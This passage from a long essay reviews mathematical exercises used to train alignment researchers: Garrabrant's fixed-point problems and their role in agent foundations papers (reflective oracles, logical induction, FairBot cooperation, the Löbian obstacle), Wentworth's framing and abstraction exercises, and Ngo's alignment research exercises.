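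The comments only partly make up for this. Under the iteration set, one reader told another that a proof of Banach's theorem had shown that there is at most one fixed point but not that there is one, which is the kind of feedback Chen wants students to get. But another posted answer is wrong and would mislead a beginner who checked their work against it. Its example of a weak contraction without a fixed point is the function that shifts every digit in an infinite string of 0s and 1s one place to the right. Whichever digit the shift puts in the empty first place, the string made up entirely of that digit doesn't change, so it is a fixed point.

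Garrabrant followed the exercises with four research posts that apply fixed-point theorems to agent foundations, so a learner could see some of the exercises' purpose within days. The exercises themselves barely hint at it. They include Löb's theorem without mentioning successors or trust, and a learner could finish all 36 problems without encountering the concept of an agent.

The exercises also give little practice in choosing what to formalise. Garrabrant has already decided, for example, that a halting tester is a function of two strings and that Kakutani's functions need closed graphs. The learner sometimes has to invent an example, such as the family of functions in problem 8, but always to fit a definition Garrabrant provides.

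## Where do fixed-point theorems appear in agent foundations research?

Garrabrant recommended the exercises because fixed-point theorems come up repeatedly in agent foundations. Papers in the field use the theorems of Kakutani, Brouwer and Löb, all for problems in which an agent has to reason about something that depends on its own reasoning, such as an opponent trying to predict the agent.

### Kakutani's theorem and reflective oracles

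In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each can read the other's code. They can't both predict each other perfectly. If the first program plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails, but then the first would have predicted that and played tails too. If each program tries to predict the other by running its code, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

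Game theory normally avoids the problem by letting players randomise, and by treating them as special objects that stand apart from the rest of the world. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, wanted players that are an ordinary part of the world they reason about. Their solution is an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult. A query consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1 and may itself flip coins and consult the oracle, and a fraction p between 0 and 1. An oracle O is reflective if it follows two rules for every M that is certain to finish:

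If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1.

If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O answers 0.

If the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random, with any odds.

The freedom to randomise prevents a paradox. Let M be a program that queries O on whether M's own chance of outputting 1 is above ½, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If O answers 1 with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. O must therefore answer 1 with certainty if x is below ½, and 0 with certainty if x is above ½. At x = ½, it may answer 1 with any probability. This is the same set-valued function that illustrated Kakutani's theorem above. Its only fixed point is ½, so the oracle can answer this query consistently only by giving each answer with probability ½.

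A full reflective oracle has to answer every query at once, and the answers depend on each other. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore use an infinite table that lists the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each query and each program's probability of outputting 1. For each table, the rules determine a set of permitted tables. A reflective oracle corresponds to a table that belongs to its own permitted set, which makes it a fixed point of the map from tables to permitted sets. The tables form a compact convex set, the permitted sets are nonempty and convex, and the map has a closed graph, so an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists.

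An agent can use the oracle to make decisions. Let u(0) and u(1) be the expected utilities of two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2

This is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent can query O on E and ½ and take the action it returns. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium against each other. In Matching Pennies, each agent plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

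Reflective oracles still have the weakness shown in Problem 8. For every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. If two drivers must choose a side of the road, one oracle sends both to the left and another sends both to the right, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either oracle.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) uses this selection. Players who learn about each other during a game need starting beliefs that give some probability to the strategies the others actually use, but those strategies depend on the others' beliefs. A reflective oracle picks one fixed point that all the players know. The resulting beliefs are limit-computable, so a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to them.

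Kakutani's theorem is also used to prove that probabilistic truth predicates exist. Tarski's theorem shows that no formula of arithmetic can define truth in arithmetic, but a theory can have a symbol for the probability of its own sentences that is accurate to within an arbitrarily small margin. A sentence equivalent to "my probability is below ½" gets a probability of exactly ½, and the theory cannot determine whether that probability is slightly below ½.

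### Brouwer's theorem and logical inductors

Logic determines the trillionth digit of π, but someone who hasn't calculated it can reasonably give each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of one in ten. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, which Carlsmith counts as conceptual research, is about how such probabilities should behave. It treats them as market prices, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A computer sets new prices every day, while a slow process of deduction keeps proving more sentences.

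*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines a logical inductor, roughly, as a computable reasoning process that no polynomial-time trading strategy can exploit. "Polynomial-time" is the usual way to formalize "reasonably fast". A strategy exploits the process if it makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

The fixed point comes in when the computer sets the day's prices. A trader's orders may depend on those prices, so the computer has to choose them knowing that the trader will react. Take a single sentence with price p, and let T(p) be the number of shares the trader buys at that price, with negative numbers for sales. The paper's construction uses the adjusted price

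p + T(p), cut off at 0 and 1

If T is continuous, this is a continuous function from [0,1] to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem the adjustment leaves some price unchanged. At that price, the trader can only buy if the price is $1 and can only sell if it is $0. A share is never worth more than $1 or less than $0, so the trader can't make a profit, whether the sentence is true or false. With many sentences, the prices form a point in a many-dimensional cube, so the proof needs the general form of Brouwer's theorem.

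If a trader buys 0.6 − p shares at price p, the adjusted price is always 0.6, so the computer sets the price at 60 cents and no trade takes place. If a trader instead buys one share at any price up to 60 cents and sells one at any higher price, the adjusted price jumps from 1 to 0 as the price passes 60 cents, so there is no fixed point. *Logical Induction* excludes this second trader by allowing only strategies that respond continuously to prices, a condition it imposes "for precisely this purpose". The program that contradicts its oracle produces the same downward jump, which a reflective oracle handles by randomising.

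The computer only needs to get close to a fixed point. It tries one set of fractional prices after another until it finds one at which the trader's profit on day n can't exceed 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so the total profit over all days is at most $1. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the search will end, though it doesn't show where the fixed point is. To handle all fast traders at once, the construction gives each a budget and combines them into a single trader that would exploit the market if any of them could.

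The diagonal lemma is also used here, to construct a sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". Traders buy if the price is going to be below 80 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sell otherwise, because it is then false. For a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the prices converge to 80 cents.

### Löb's theorem and programs that cooperate

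In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The dilemma changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two CliqueBots cooperate. But if one copy's code contains an extra comment, both defect.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if and only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Let A be the sentence "the first program cooperates" and B the sentence "the second program cooperates". From the code of the two programs, arithmetic proves

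□B → A and □A → B

Mutual cooperation follows in three steps:

1. A proof of "A and B" also yields a proof of A and a proof of B. Arithmetic therefore proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
2. Together with the facts about the code, this gives □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
3. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves A ∧ B.

Both programs find their proofs and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev and note that mutual defection seems just as consistent at first sight. The programs cooperate because cooperation is the action that a proof triggers. The same three steps show that when each program instead defects if and only if it can prove the other defects, both will defect.

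If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, since it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, so it misses the gain from defecting against them. PrudentBot corrects this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. It looks for this second proof in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires knowing that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove the falsehood "DefectBot cooperates". Peano arithmetic can't prove this about itself, by Gödel's second theorem. Someone who has done Garrabrant's diagonal exercises would have little trouble with this argument.

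FairBot has to search through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) adapts Löb's theorem to programs that consider only proofs up to some length k, and shows that two such FairBots cooperate if k is large enough. Levine lists how large k must be as an open problem in *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, and suggests starting by programming two agents in a weak logic and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. That would make a good exercise because the answer is a definite number. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the first formal version of this theory for programs with limited resources in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

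### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem also prevents a parent agent from proving □Safe(a) → Safe(a) in general, so the parent can't trust a successor with the same axioms. LessWrong's page on tiling agents calls this failure of trust the "Löbian obstacle".

The same theorem helps FairBot and hinders the parent because the implication □φ → φ has a different source in each case. FairBot's code makes it true for the sentence "both programs cooperate", because finding a proof causes the programs to cooperate. A proof that a bridge is safe doesn't make the bridge safe, so to get from the proof to the safety, the parent would need general trust in its own system's proofs.

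Logical inductors have a weaker kind of self-trust. In the long run, a logical inductor assigns a sentence a probability of at least about 95%, given that it will later assign that sentence a probability above 95%. The exception is paradoxical sentences, on which it can still expect its later probabilities to be wrong. An inductor based on Peano arithmetic also learns to expect that no contradiction will appear in proofs up to any computable length, though it never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent. These results cover only beliefs, so a parent agent would still need a way to use them to decide which successor to build.

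### The converse Lawvere problem

The *Fixed Points* sequence ends with four research posts. One derives Kakutani's theorem from a version of Brouwer's theorem that uses infinitely small numbers, by treating the vertical segment in a set-valued function's graph as an infinitely steep ramp. The other three are about a single open problem.

Suppose an agent observes another agent and then chooses between two actions. If X is the space of all agents, the agent's policy is a function from X to [0,1] that gives its probability of choosing the first action for each agent it might observe. Garrabrant wants policies to be continuous, so that a small change in the other agent changes the response only a little. Let f map each agent to its policy. Is there a space X for which f is continuous and every continuous policy belongs to some agent?

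The question reverses Lawvere's theorem, since continuous functions from [0,1] to itself already have fixed points and the covering function is what's missing.

Such a space would also give a new proof of Brouwer's theorem in one dimension, because Lawvere's argument would then apply to the interval.

Garrabrant originally asked for a stronger result, a one-to-one match between agents and policies that is continuous in both directions. Sam Eisenstat proved this impossible. The match would give every continuous function on [0,1] a fixed point that varied continuously with the function, which the answer to Problem 8 rules out. The exercise therefore settles the research question almost directly. David Simmons later ruled out the weaker version for every locally compact Polish space, a large class that includes Euclidean space of any finite dimension.

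*The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) strengthens the requirement on f. For every continuous function g from agents to policies, there must be some agent x with f(x) = g(x). This would allow a "true FairBot", which cooperates with each opponent with exactly the probability that the opponent cooperates with it. If it met an UnfairBot, which cooperates with the probability that its opponent defects, both would cooperate with probability ½.

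In the last post, agents are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, and "computable with the oracle" replaces "continuous". With this change, a covering function exists, and so does the stronger kind that Garrabrant wanted for FairBot. Brouwer's theorem also follows, but the proof is circular because the oracle's existence depends on Kakutani's theorem.

McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, returns to the topological problem and states that no suitable space X exists, at least among spaces whose policies have a well-behaved topology of their own (the "exponential topology"). McCallum also gives one set of agents two topologies, a finer one for when they act and a coarser one for when others observe them. The agents are strings of 0s and 1s as long as the first uncountable ordinal. According to the preprint, a continuous function then covers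 every policy, and Brouwer's theorem follows in every dimension by Lawvere's argument.

Both proofs have serious errors. The negative one works inside a restricted collection of numbers that is closed under computation. It needs a continuous function on [0,1] that belongs to this restricted setting but has no fixed point in the collection. Such functions exist on the square but not on the interval. If f(q) = q for some fraction q, then q is a fixed point in the collection. If f fixes no fraction, a computer with a description of f can tell whether f moves each fraction left or right and close in on a fixed point by repeated halving, so that point is also in the collection.

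A covering function g does exist for these two topologies, but the positive result fails at the step from g to Brouwer's theorem. Lawvere's argument requires each agent's response to itself, d(a) = g(a)(a), to be continuous in the coarser topology. A continuous function on strings of 0s and 1s can jump between two values without taking any in between. So if d were continuous, there would be a continuous policy k that takes only the values 0 and 1, with k = 0 wherever d is at least ⅔ and k = 1 wherever d is at most ⅓. This k would never equal d. But some agent a would have k as its policy, giving k(a) = g(a)(a) = d(a), a contradiction, so d can't be continuous.

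The preprint therefore doesn't settle Garrabrant's topological problem. McCallum also left open whether a smaller set of agents would be enough, and suggested limiting the agents' computing time to get shorter strings. Alex Mennen showed in the comments on McCallum's summary of the work, *Scott Garrabrant’s problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, that a polynomial-time limit shortens the strings much less than McCallum had expected, and McCallum accepted the correction.

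### What the exercises leave out

Fixed-point theorems are central to one part of agent foundations, the study of self-referential reasoning, but less prominent elsewhere in the field. Levine's general survey of mathematics for AI safety covers Löb's theorem in a section on logic and game theory, and the question of what an agent's goals and beliefs are in a separate section on probability and causality.

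The argument for the exercises is that they prepare people to read and extend this research, which is consistent with Garrabrant's admission that they have no direct connection to AI safety. Judging by these papers, they prepare people well for the reading, since a learner who has finished the sets could follow the main steps of the arguments about oracles, market prices and FairBots.

Extending this research requires choosing the right definitions, a skill that the exercises hardly touch. In each of these papers, the fixed-point theorem applies only after someone has found the right definition. Fallenstein and colleagues had to let an oracle randomise when a probability is exactly p, and Garrabrant and colleagues had to restrict the market to continuous traders. Given those choices, the existence proofs are fairly standard. To practise this skill, learners might be given the program that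 contradicts its oracle and write rules that an oracle could follow. Other learners could check the answer by looking for a program that makes the rules impossible to follow.

The 36 exercises give no practice in choosing problems. Garrabrant's question about agents and policies went through several versions, and each time somebody had to judge whether an answer would be worth having. Garrabrant suspected that reflective oracles might already provide every benefit of the topological space except simplicity. If so, a researcher has to decide whether simplicity is worth years of work on the original problem.

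## How do the framing and abstraction exercises train pattern recognition?

To apply a theorem to a real system, someone must first notice that the system is of the kind the theorem covers. Alignment researcher John Wentworth designed exercises for this step in *Framing Practicum*, a sequence of LessWrong posts that began in 2021. Each post teaches one frame, a general pattern people can use to decide which questions to ask about a system and what to ignore. Wentworth thinks much of the practical value of mathematics comes from framing tools like these, more than from detailed calculations or elaborate models.

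Wentworth wrote six of the eleven posts, and Aysajan Eziz, Wentworth's apprentice, wrote three. DirectedEvolution (2021) wrote one on semistable equilibrium, and tailcalled (2022) wrote one on general factors.

| Frame | Author | When to think of it | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibrium | Wentworth | A system returns to the same state after a disturbance | What would change the state it returns to? |
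| Bistability | Wentworth | A system with a continuous range of states always settles into one of two | How hard a kick would switch it? |
| Dynamic equilibrium | Wentworth | The parts keep changing, but their overall distribution doesn't | How fast do parts enter and leave each state? |
| Timescale separation | Wentworth | One process is much faster or slower than another | Which process can we treat as constant, or as already settled? |
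| Turnover time | Wentworth | A system keeps replacing its parts | How long does replacement take? |
| Incentive | Eziz | Some actions earn more of a resource than others | Which unintended actions also earn it? |
| Selection incentive | Eziz | Somebody or something picks items by a visible feature | What else has that feature? |
| Comparative advantage | Wentworth | Several adjustable parts serve several goals | At what ratio does each part trade one goal for another? |
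| Semistable equilibrium | DirectedEvolution | A point attracts on one side and repels on the other | How close is the system to the point of no return? |
| General factor | tailcalled | Many outcomes rise and fall together | What cause do they share? |
| Dynamic programming | Eziz | A problem contains smaller versions of itself | What is the best first step if we already know how to do the rest? |

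Most of these frames come from a particular subject, and the posts apply them outside it. Economics students learn comparative advantage as a reason for countries to trade. In the *Framing Practicum* post on comparative advantage, Wentworth applies it to a single company with two orchards. Growing one more unit of apples means growing half a unit fewer bananas at Xenia, and a whole unit fewer at Yuma. If Xenia grows one more unit of apples and Yuma one less, the company has as many apples as before and half a unit more bananas, without any trade. The same reasoning applies to a car whose designer can reduce noise more cheaply in the engine than in the air conditioner.

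### Noticing and asking

Wentworth compares using a frame to a trigger-action pattern, which is a habit of the form "when this happens, do that". The trigger is noticing that the frame applies, and the action is asking the questions that go with it. Wentworth thinks noticing is the hard part.

Each post trains the two steps separately. In the challenge, the learner comes up with three examples of the pattern unlike any they have seen before. In the bonus exercise, the learner asks the frame's questions about each example. Wentworth expects the two exercises to take 15 to 30 minutes in total.

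A later post, *MATS Models*, gives two reasons for insisting on new examples. Wentworth believes that people who know a mathematical concept very often fail to use it because they don't notice that it applies in an unfamiliar situation. Searching for such situations may make them easier to recognise. New examples also tend to be borderline, so deciding whether they count makes the learner work out which parts of the concept are essential. The exercise adjusts to the learner, too, since someone who has already seen many examples has to find stranger ones.

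The *Framing Practicum* gives learners a frame, and they have to find cases that fit it. Kuhn describes a similar exercise that runs the other way, in which physics students are given a pendulum and have to learn to see it as a ball on a slope. Practice at one may well help with the other, but someone facing a problem they don't understand has to choose among all the frames they know, rather than being given one. A mixed set of unlabelled cases would be closer to the skill that Wentworth wants to train.

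The exercise on timescale separation does a little of this. For each of their examples from the three earlier posts, learners look for a question with a timescale short enough to treat the system as constant, or long enough to treat it as already settled. One solver also listed examples where the frame didn't apply, which the instructions didn't require.

### A marble in a bowl

The first post begins with a marble in a round bowl. Wherever the marble starts, it settles at the bottom, and it returns there after a poke. This is a stable equilibrium, a state the system returns to after a small enough push. In the language of the fixed-point exercises, points to the left of the equilibrium move right and points to its right move left.

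Poking a marble in a bowl moves it for a while, but tipping or bending the bowl changes where the marble comes to rest. So does giving the marble an electric charge and bringing another charged object near it. Someone who wants to predict where the marble will be in an hour can ignore small pokes and track changes to the bowl.

A reader called habryka answered the challenge with the number of houses on fire in a metropolitan area. The number is usually close to zero. When it rises, firefighters bring it down, and even a big fire eventually burns itself out.

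Richard Korzekwa gave the messiness of an apartment as an example. A thorough clean or a bad week changes it temporarily, but it drifts back to being a little messy. For the bonus exercise, Korzekwa guessed that the equilibrium is the point where a bit more tidying is worth exactly the trouble it takes, including the nuisance of having put things where they are hard to find. If so, a big clean-up has only a temporary effect. Better storage shifts the equilibrium by making things easier both to put away and to find again, so it is the better first step for someone who wants a permanently tidier apartment.

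The choice of frame affects what people notice. Suppose five fires start in a city each day and each burns for two hours. On average, 5 × 2/24 fires are burning at any moment, or about 0.4. If we think of this as a stable equilibrium, we treat a single fire as noise and ask what keeps the number low. Thinking of it as a dynamic equilibrium leads us to look at the rates at which fires start and end, and we see that putting each fire out in half the time lowers the average as much as preventing half the fires.

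DirectedEvolution found the challenge difficult until realising that the solver decides what belongs to the system. Making that decision is a small-scale version of choosing what to formalise. For example, somebody describing lunch at a picnic can leave out cooking, and then the stable equilibrium is empty plates and full stomachs. A restaurant owner has to include cooking, and sees a stock of food that stays roughly constant as customers eat it and cooks replace it.

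The next post, on bistability, replaces the bowl with a double bowl that has a hump in the middle, so the marble can come to rest on either side. Wentworth's favourite examples are from digital electronics, where a circuit called a buffer makes low voltages lower (1 V becomes 0.01 V) and high voltages higher (4 V becomes 4.99 V). Without it, a 5 V signal would fade a little at each step until nobody could tell whether it was meant to be high or low.

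A system with one stable equilibrium returns to it after every small push, whereas a system with two can store a record of which side it was last pushed to. The question is then how large a push would move the system over the barrier between the two equilibria, rather than what shifts the equilibrium. A higher barrier protects a stored bit from random noise for longer, but also makes the bit harder to write.

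One answer to the bonus exercise was about typing. A finger has to be about 2 cm off at the end of its movement to hit the wrong key, but a much smaller error at the start can have the same effect, as when a typist begins with both hands in the wrong place and types gibberish. The solver checked this against experience and found that hardly any of their typos were misses. Most were letters in the wrong order, which suggests that the fingers are accurate and the errors come from somewhere else. This is about the best result one could hope for from the exercise, because the frame led to a prediction the solver could check.

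### Answers that don't have to be right

Wentworth tells solvers that their examples "don't need to be good, they don't need to be useful", only new to them. Wentworth promises to upvote every complete answer, even if parts of it are wrong, and asks others to do the same. Wentworth also asks critics to build on the promising ideas and ignore the weak ones, and will delete unkind comments even if they are valuable.

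These rules are adapted from earlier LessWrong challenges, which included coming up with fifty ways to send something to the moon. The rationale is that people learn fast by posting wrong things in public but find it frightening, and if others look down on them the first time they try it, they will learn not to do it again. The rules seem reasonable for an exercise in producing ideas, since people who judge each idea as they think of it tend to produce few.

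The rules allow correction. When habryka proposed a very heavy rock as a stable equilibrium, someone replied that the rock would return to its old weight if mud caked onto it, because the mud would fall off, but not if a piece broke off. TurnTrout suggested a dog that patrols a house for food and goes back to its route after someone feeds it, though not if someone takes it away in a car. Wentworth used this example to introduce a related pattern, the stable cycle, in which a system returns to a sequence of states.

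Other mistakes got through. One reader argued that a planet stays in an elliptical orbit after a small disturbance, and nobody objected. The planet does, but in a different ellipse, so it is unlike the marble. Another reader also thought of orbits but dropped the example after realising that a push changes an orbit permanently. When DirectedEvolution speculated about why humans have three of a certain kind of immune-system gene, a reader was delighted to have a gap in their knowledge filled, and DirectedEvolution had to explain that this was a hypothesis from a student taking a first course in immunology.

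A discussion under Wentworth's (2021) post on dynamic equilibrium is more instructive. The post describes a box of air in which molecules constantly move about, but the number in the upper left quarter stays about the same because as many enter as leave. DirectedEvolution gave the replacement of cells in the human body as an example, and stated that red blood cells make up less than 0.1% of the body's cells but 65% of those it replaces. Wentworth couldn't see how this was possible for cells that last for months. DirectedEvolution then found a mistake in the units and raised the estimate from 30 billion red blood cells to almost 3 trillion, or about 8% of all cells. Wentworth was much less confused after that.

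The corrected number is still about eight times too low. In a dynamic equilibrium, the number of cells equals the number replaced per day times the number of days each one lasts. DirectedEvolution had already calculated that the body replaces about 200 billion red blood cells a day, and each lasts about 120 days, which gives 24 trillion. That is roughly 65% of the 37 trillion cells in DirectedEvolution's total, so red blood cells have the same share of the body's cells as of its turnover, and there was no puzzle to solve. The two people were capable and friendly and had all the information they needed, but they stopped when the answer began to feel right. The bonus exercise for this frame is about these same rates.

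People who set exercises got franker criticism than people who solved them. DirectedEvolution introduced semistable equilibrium with the race in *Rebel Without a Cause*, where two drivers speed towards a cliff. A driver who stops at the edge is safe, but one who goes over it falls faster and faster. A mathematical example is a quantity x that changes at the rate x². Below zero, x rises towards zero and slows down, while above zero it grows faster and faster.

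Wentworth called the frame "bizarre" but awarded the post $40 for the ideas it produced, and would have paid $10 more for a better name and a cleaner formal definition. In a comment on DirectedEvolution's post, Wentworth also objected that semistable fixed points almost never occur, because the slightest change to the system destroys them. If the rate is x² + 0.01 instead of x², there is no equilibrium. If it is x² − 0.01, there are two, a stable one at −0.1 and an unstable one at 0.1. (The S-shaped curves used earlier for Problem 8 have a semistable fixed point only at the two values of t where a pair of fixed points appears or disappears.) DirectedEvolution replied that a system may approach such a point so slowly, and be disturbed so rarely, that we often find the system near it.

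A solver in the same thread suspected that two of their three examples, meteors and the build-up of nuclear weapons, were not really semistable, but no one told them whether they were right.

A learner can finish with three examples and a handful of upvotes without knowing whether the examples fit the pattern or only look like they do. They also can't tell whether they are improving, since every complete answer earns the same response. Eziz's post on incentives gives an example of the risk in this sort of arrangement. The Indian government buys certain crops at a guaranteed price if they meet a minimum standard, and farmers whose crops exceed that standard mix in small stones to increase the quantity. An upvote for any three examples is a much weaker temptation, but it rewards only completeness.

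The first post already contains a partial remedy, Wentworth's recommendation that solvers name a few ways to poke their system. Asking whether the system returns after being poked from each side would have shown that the rock and the planet were bad examples, without anyone having to criticize the solvers. Some later challenges are easier to check. The one on comparative advantage requires solvers to state the goals and the parts that serve them. The *Framing Practicum* post on turnover time requires them to estimate a time for each example, which someone else can compare with a measured time.

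### Exercises in abstraction

All the frames are abstractions. In *Public Static*, Wentworth illustrates the idea with a gas made up of a huge number of particles. We can throw away almost everything about the individual particles, keep their number and average energy, and still predict the pressure very accurately. For a simple gas such as helium, the pressure is

⅔ × number of particles × average energy of motion ÷ volume

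Doubling the number of particles in the same container at the same average energy therefore doubles the pressure, whatever each particle is doing. A good abstraction discards a lot of information and keeps what we need for the predictions we care about.

RohanS wrote a long introduction to abstraction on LessWrong, with exercises for readers of any background. According to RohanS, someone who has an abstraction can use it to recognise new examples and to produce them, and the exercises cover both uses. Readers list abstractions with precise definitions, then problem-solving techniques, then recurring devices in stories, giving examples of each one and some insight it provides. They finish by thinking of three more categories of their own.

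Readers can check their answers more fully for some categories than for others. One of RohanS's lists is from computer science, where a language is any set of strings. Every finite language is regular, every regular language is context-free, and every context-free language is decidable, meaning that some program can always tell whether a string belongs to it. Anything true of all decidable languages is therefore true of the others on this list. A reader can look up every step in a textbook. Readers have no comparable way to check an opinion about what makes a scene in a novel work, and RohanS usually advises continuing until you feel that you have a good grasp of how rich the category is.

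RohanS also tried two more ambitious exercises, which were to look for useful abstractions that other people already had and to invent useful ones that were missing. They produced ideas like "Study more math", which RohanS had already had. RohanS concluded that being aware of abstraction is no shortcut to important ideas, though it does make people less likely to miss a general lesson. This result is some evidence for Wentworth's narrower approach. Someone who recognises bistability knows to ask how large a kick would switch the system to its other state, but recognising that something is an abstraction doesn't suggest a specific question.

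In a reversed version of the exercise, Wentworth asked LessWrong readers for problems that seemed to involve abstraction, planning to show how to set them up mathematically without solving them. Wentworth's own suggestions included how people learn a new word from very few examples, and how a street map can correspond to a city when it leaves out nearly everything. Another was impact measures, which are meant to capture how much an AI's actions change the world. People care about objects such as vases and houses, not individual atoms, so an impact measure presumably has to be defined in terms of such objects too.

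One reader asked how socially constructed concepts work. Trees would exist even if nobody had a concept of them, but Christmas would not. Adulthood is in between, because people differ in age, but the line a society draws also affects who may sign a contract. Other readers disagreed about whether chairs or even trees were socially constructed, and Wentworth took the disagreement as a sign that the topic needed attention. Open problems like these can't serve as exercises with answers, but they give readers practice in finding something worth formalising, and readers can see from their disagreements where a definition is needed.

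### From examples to conjectures

Wentworth developed the approach further in the summer of 2022 as a mentor in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers then called SERI MATS. *MATS Models* describes the workshops and includes a framing exercise on broader concepts such as addition, information channels, competition and agents. Wentworth didn't know how often people should repeat the workshops or whether the skills would last.

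In the workshop on prototypical examples, participants take a technical paper from a field they don't know and stop after each sentence of the abstract to describe a concrete example of what it might be about. They guess instead of looking up every unfamiliar term. A partner complains whenever the example is too vague, though according to Wentworth, practically nobody complains enough. The exercise is modelled on a habit of the physicist Richard Feynman. When mathematicians stated a theorem to him, he imagined a ball that changed colour or grew hair with each new condition. If the conclusion was false of the ball, he told them the theorem was wrong.

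A later version of the workshop, which RohanS describes in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, began with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Participants thought of continuous functions from a disc to itself and found a fixed point of each. A quarter turn, for instance, fixes only the centre, and a reflection fixes a whole diameter. The method also shows why the theorem needs its conditions. If we cut a hole in the middle of the disc, the quarter turn is still continuous but no longer fixes any point.

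This would go well with Garrabrant's exercises, in which a learner might prove the theorem without picturing such a function. At least in mathematics, it also lets learners check their answers, which the framing challenge does not, because they can test whether the function maps a proposed fixed point to itself. After trying the exercises with Eziz, Wentworth decided that prototypical examples should come before the framing exercises.

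In the Existing Evidence exercise, participants choose a claim and look for existing evidence about it. In the later version, they look for the closest real-world analogy to an alignment proposal. One such proposal is debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. Wentworth compared it to a jury trial and took the mistakes that juries make as a bad sign. RohanS was inclined to agree but wanted to hear the best case for debate first. That caution is sensible, because the analogy alone doesn't show that juries go wrong for reasons that would also apply to debates between AIs.

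The conjecture workshop is the exercise closest to the work of agent foundations. One person tries to turn an intuition into a mathematical claim while a partner asks for examples, repeats back what they understood and avoids adding ideas. In Wentworth's example, a host is planning a party for ten people. If each guest could spend the evening in five ways, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million, and the host wants one particular combination. To get it, the host has to send everyone an invitation with the same time and place. The general claim is that a system can steer the world into a small set of outcomes only if its actions "point in the same direction".

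The pair then has to say what kind of mathematical object each part of this claim is, and test the resulting definition by "wiggling" the example. The party could be on Friday or Saturday, so the definition should allow either day, but it should not allow half the invitations to name one day and half the other. If the definition allows too much or too little, the pair revises it.

Wentworth later decided that the instructions for the second group had left out an important point, that a conjecture needs one set of properties to assume and another to derive from them. Many participants stopped after formally defining their intuition, so they had no claim to prove or refute. In the party example, they might have assumed that the host gets all ten guests into one room far more often than chance would, and then tried to prove that the invitations must share information about the time and place.

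## Can questions about alignment itself be set and marked as exercises?

Few of the exercises described so far require a learner to explain what might go wrong with a proposal for aligning an AI. *Alignment research exercises* (2022), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, contains a few dozen questions, many of which do require this. The questions cover reward learning (working out what people want from what they do), agency, reinforcement learning, neural networks, alignment theory, agent foundations, and evolution and economics.

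Ngo assumed that readers knew roughly as much as someone who had taken AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Each exercise has one, two or three stars for difficulty. Some test standard knowledge of machine learning, and others are open research questions. Ngo hadn't tried to solve them all and warned that the ratings might be very inaccurate. The list also includes exercises whose value Ngo doubted, so learners were meant to keep asking whether each one was useful.

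Ngo also invited readers to send in answers and more exercises, ideally ones that "can be stated clearly, and seem well-defined, but lead into interesting depths". This describes a puzzle well, but it leaves out what Evan Chen cares about most, a solution to compare one's attempt with. Ngo linked to answers for only some of the questions.

Several of the others have answers that a learner can work out and check. In one, 1,000 people own a left shoe each, 1,001 people own a right shoe each, and any matching pair sells for $10. The learner has to find the "core", the set of ways to divide the money that leave no group able to do better by trading among themselves. Everyone together can earn $10,000. If any one right-shoe owner stays at home, the rest can still earn $10,000, so they won't accept less, and nothing is left for that owner. Every right-shoe owner therefore gets nothing. Any left-shoe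 owner can team up with one of them and make $10, so each left-shoe owner must get at least $10, which uses up the $10,000. The core therefore contains only one division, in which the left-shoe owners get all the money because one shoe in 2,001 is surplus. A learner who finds this hard to believe has reached the interesting question of whether the core is a sensible prediction of how people bargain.

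A two-star question has an equally definite answer. Ngo asks how training a model to imitate successful sequences of actions is related to policy gradient, a standard method of reinforcement learning, when the reward R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If π(τ) is the probability that the model produces the sequence τ, policy gradient adjusts the model in the direction

E[R(τ) ∇log π(τ)]

Failures contribute nothing to this average, so it equals

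P(success) × E[∇log π(τ) given success]

The second factor is the direction in which imitation would adjust the model, so both methods adjust it in the same direction as long as the successes come from the current model. Policy gradient takes much smaller steps when success is rare. If imitation uses a fixed collection of old successes, it gradually diverges from policy gradient as the model changes.

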